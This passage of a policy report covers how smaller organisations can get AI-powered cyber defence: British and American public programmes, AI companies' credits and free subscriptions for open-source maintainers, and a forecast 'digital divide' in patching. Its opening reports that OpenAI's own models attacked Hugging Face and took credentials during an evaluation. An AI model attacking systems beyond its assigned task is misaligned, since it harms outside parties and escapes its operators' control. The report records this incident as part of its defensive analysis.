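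Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack while it was evaluating them. Rules about which customers may use a model could not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI was running the models itself.

A company has to own or rent powerful computers to run GLM-5.2, and it needs someone who can interpret the results. Hugging Face had both. Marlow would do better to choose an incident-response firm in advance and ask which models the firm could use if a provider refused.

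### Paying for defence together

Public programmes could help firms that would never apply for access. Small firms could benefit from the defensive agents of Britain's planned Cyber Shield without choosing a model or passing a review, but the platform doesn't exist yet. An agent that suits a power company may be too costly or disruptive for a tile maker, so the benefit to small firms depends on someone building agents that suit them.

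The other British plan, a £70 million centre to look for flaws, relies on a method that already works. OpenAI spent $1.2 million on its search of the Linux kernel, so £70 million would cover about 75 such searches if the centre spent it all on model use. But much of the money will have to go to staff who check the findings and help with repairs.

The American executive order takes a similar approach. It directs officials to set up a clearing house with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate searches for flaws, confirm them and decide which fixes are most urgent. This could reduce the duplicate reports that have burdened the Linux maintainers. Participation is voluntary, however, and the order creates no new fund. It directs the White House budget office to find out whether existing grants have money available, and CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks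 and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate".

AI companies are funding some of this work. Anthropic launched a $15 million programme that gives state, local, tribal and territorial governments in the United States credits, training and help from its engineers. StateScoop reports that the credits are for publicly available models and that the programme is separate from Glasswing. The training may help a town with unpatched computers more than a stronger model would.

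Volunteer programmers can get free AI subscriptions. In February, Anthropic offered six months to maintainers of projects with at least 5,000 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks on the code-sharing site) or a million downloads a month from one software library. OpenAI followed in March with six months of a $200-a-month plan (Willison 2026, *Codex for Open Source*). Anthropic has since lowered its bar and now accepts 200,000 monthly downloads across several libraries, among other ways to qualify (*Thank you for everything you ship*).

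Popularity is an imperfect measure of need. A product that thousands of companies use may depend on a small component with 20,000 downloads a month, whose only maintainer could miss the threshold. A subscription worth $1,200 also doesn't give a volunteer more time to check reports. European maintainers face new paperwork too, because the reporting duties in the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September (TNW, 2026).

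### The digital divide

In May 2025 the NCSC forecast a "digital divide" by 2027 between organisations that can keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that become more vulnerable. The forecast predates Mythos, Daybreak and the access rules, and it concerned organisations' ability to defend themselves, regardless of which models they can use.

The gap in access to models opened suddenly and has since narrowed. In April 2026 about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview. By October any security team or individual researcher could apply for a newer and cheaper Mythos model. Admission is still selective, and the June order showed that foreign organisations can lose access faster than they gained it.

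The gap in repair has been slower to close. Companies that scanned their own code patched flaws much faster than volunteer maintainers did. In Qualys's data, the share of known-exploited flaws still open after a week rose between 2024 and 2025. Because that share is an average, it shows that organisations were falling behind in general, but not whether the slowest were falling further behind the fastest.

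Some of the attacks hit poorly staffed organisations, as the NCSC's forecast would suggest. Half the victims of the August campaign against print-management software were schools, and the July attacks on water systems exploited equipment that some operators may not have known was online.

Other cases fit less well. The companies named in Japan's October figures were large, and Hugging Face had skilled staff, AI monitoring and its own computers but still lost credentials. Size and expertise don't guarantee protection, though they may help an organisation recover. An understaffed school might take months to notice an intrusion, whereas Hugging Face detected its own within days.

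Measuring the divide would require following the same organisations for several years and comparing break-in rates between those that patch quickly and those that don't. Insurers could do this with their own claims. The most important years are 2026 and 2027, because the NCSC expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' ability during 2027, and slow organisations would then face much stronger attackers while their own defences stayed the same.
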